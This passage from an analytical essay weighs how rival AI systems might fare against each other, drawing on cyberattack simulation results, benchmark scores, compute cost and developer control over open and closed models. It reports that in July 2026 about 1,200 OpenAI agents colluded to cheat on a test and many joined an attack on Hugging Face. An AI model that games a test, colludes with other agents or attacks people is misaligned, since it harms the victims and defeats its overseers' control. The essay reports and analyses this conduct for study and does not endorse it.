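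Help Net Security reports that two other models completed the attack, Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos's success rate was twice as high, but how much more powerful that makes it depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. An attacker with unlimited attempts will probably succeed with either model, while one that loses its access after a single failure has much more reason to prefer Mythos.

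The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A rival AI would look for the intruder and close the openings it used, and might attack in return. AISI says its results do not show how well these models would do against defended company systems.

Scores on general indexes are even harder to turn into odds of victory. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, rates Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on two of its own indexes. Claude leads by 368 to 337 (1.09 times Kimi's score) on the index that Raschka used, and by 65 to 47 (1.38 times) on the one that Tom's Hardware cites. If these were ratios of strength, Claude's chance of winning at *m* = 2 would be 54 percent by the first index and 66 percent by the second. Neither index measures what the models could do to each other.

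### Computing power and permissions

More computing power can make up for months of lag. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours when it could use 2 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours when it could use 10 million. If time horizons double every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress.

The same study found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. An open model with five times the token budget could therefore do better than a closed one if extra tokens helped it as much as they helped GPT-5.3 Codex. But a weaker model might benefit less, because it might spend the extra tokens repeating the same mistakes.

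Weaker models can also be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from China. The same budget would pay for about 45 times as many of these tasks with DeepSeek. The lower cost doesn't help with tasks DeepSeek can't do, but if a conflict consists of many tasks it can do, such as checking thousands of machines for known flaws, the weaker AI could get more done.

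Developers decide how much computing power an AI gets and how the AI may use it. A company that runs a closed model can monitor it, block some requests, ban users or withdraw the model altogether. A developer permanently loses these options once it publishes a model's weights. In a conflict between two AIs, a developer could therefore switch off the more capable closed model while copies of the weaker open one kept running on private machines.

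### How agents have treated other agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated on unsanctioned efforts to cheat on a test, and many of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

This is weak evidence about how rivals would behave, because the agents had little to compete for. A way to fool the scoring program could help every agent that learned it, and no agent's score fell because another's rose. If two AIs were dividing 100 units of computing power, one could get more only if the other got less. Agents from the same developer also probably had similar training, which should make it easier for them to predict and trust one another.

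The episode is more informative about how strong one side could be. An AI's copies would have to coordinate to get the advantage that larger numbers have under Lanchester's square law. If copies can divide up work and share what they learn, an AI with enough hardware to run many of them can use them more effectively.

When Hugging Face came under attack, it first asked closed frontier models for help, but they refused because of their safeguards. It then used GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about the spread of Chinese models. This was probably the July attack, in which case GLM was helping defend against OpenAI's agents.

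Unlike the security matches described earlier, this was a real attack, with no rules that both sides had accepted. It still differed from a war between two AIs, because people at Hugging Face chose GLM and directed the defense, and GLM had no resources of its own to protect. The attacking agents sought information about their test, not anything GLM controlled. The case is better evidence about the effect of permissions, since the defenders could not use more capable models when safeguards blocked those models from helping.

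### AIs without resources of their own

Models from competing developers already work alongside each other. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT. Closed American models still led on several of the main tests at the time. Generally less capable models therefore gained share on this service because customers chose them, without any fight or agreement between the models.

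None of the AI systems discussed here has held resources of its own and had to choose between dividing them with a weaker rival and trying to take everything. People and companies own the chips that these models run on, so a model would not get to keep the hardware of a competitor it disabled, and it would have no authority to accept an offer of half the hardware. The lack of open fighting between models in daily use is therefore not evidence that AIs prefer to settle. The attack on Hugging Face does not show that they prefer conquest either, since the agents had no settlement to turn down.
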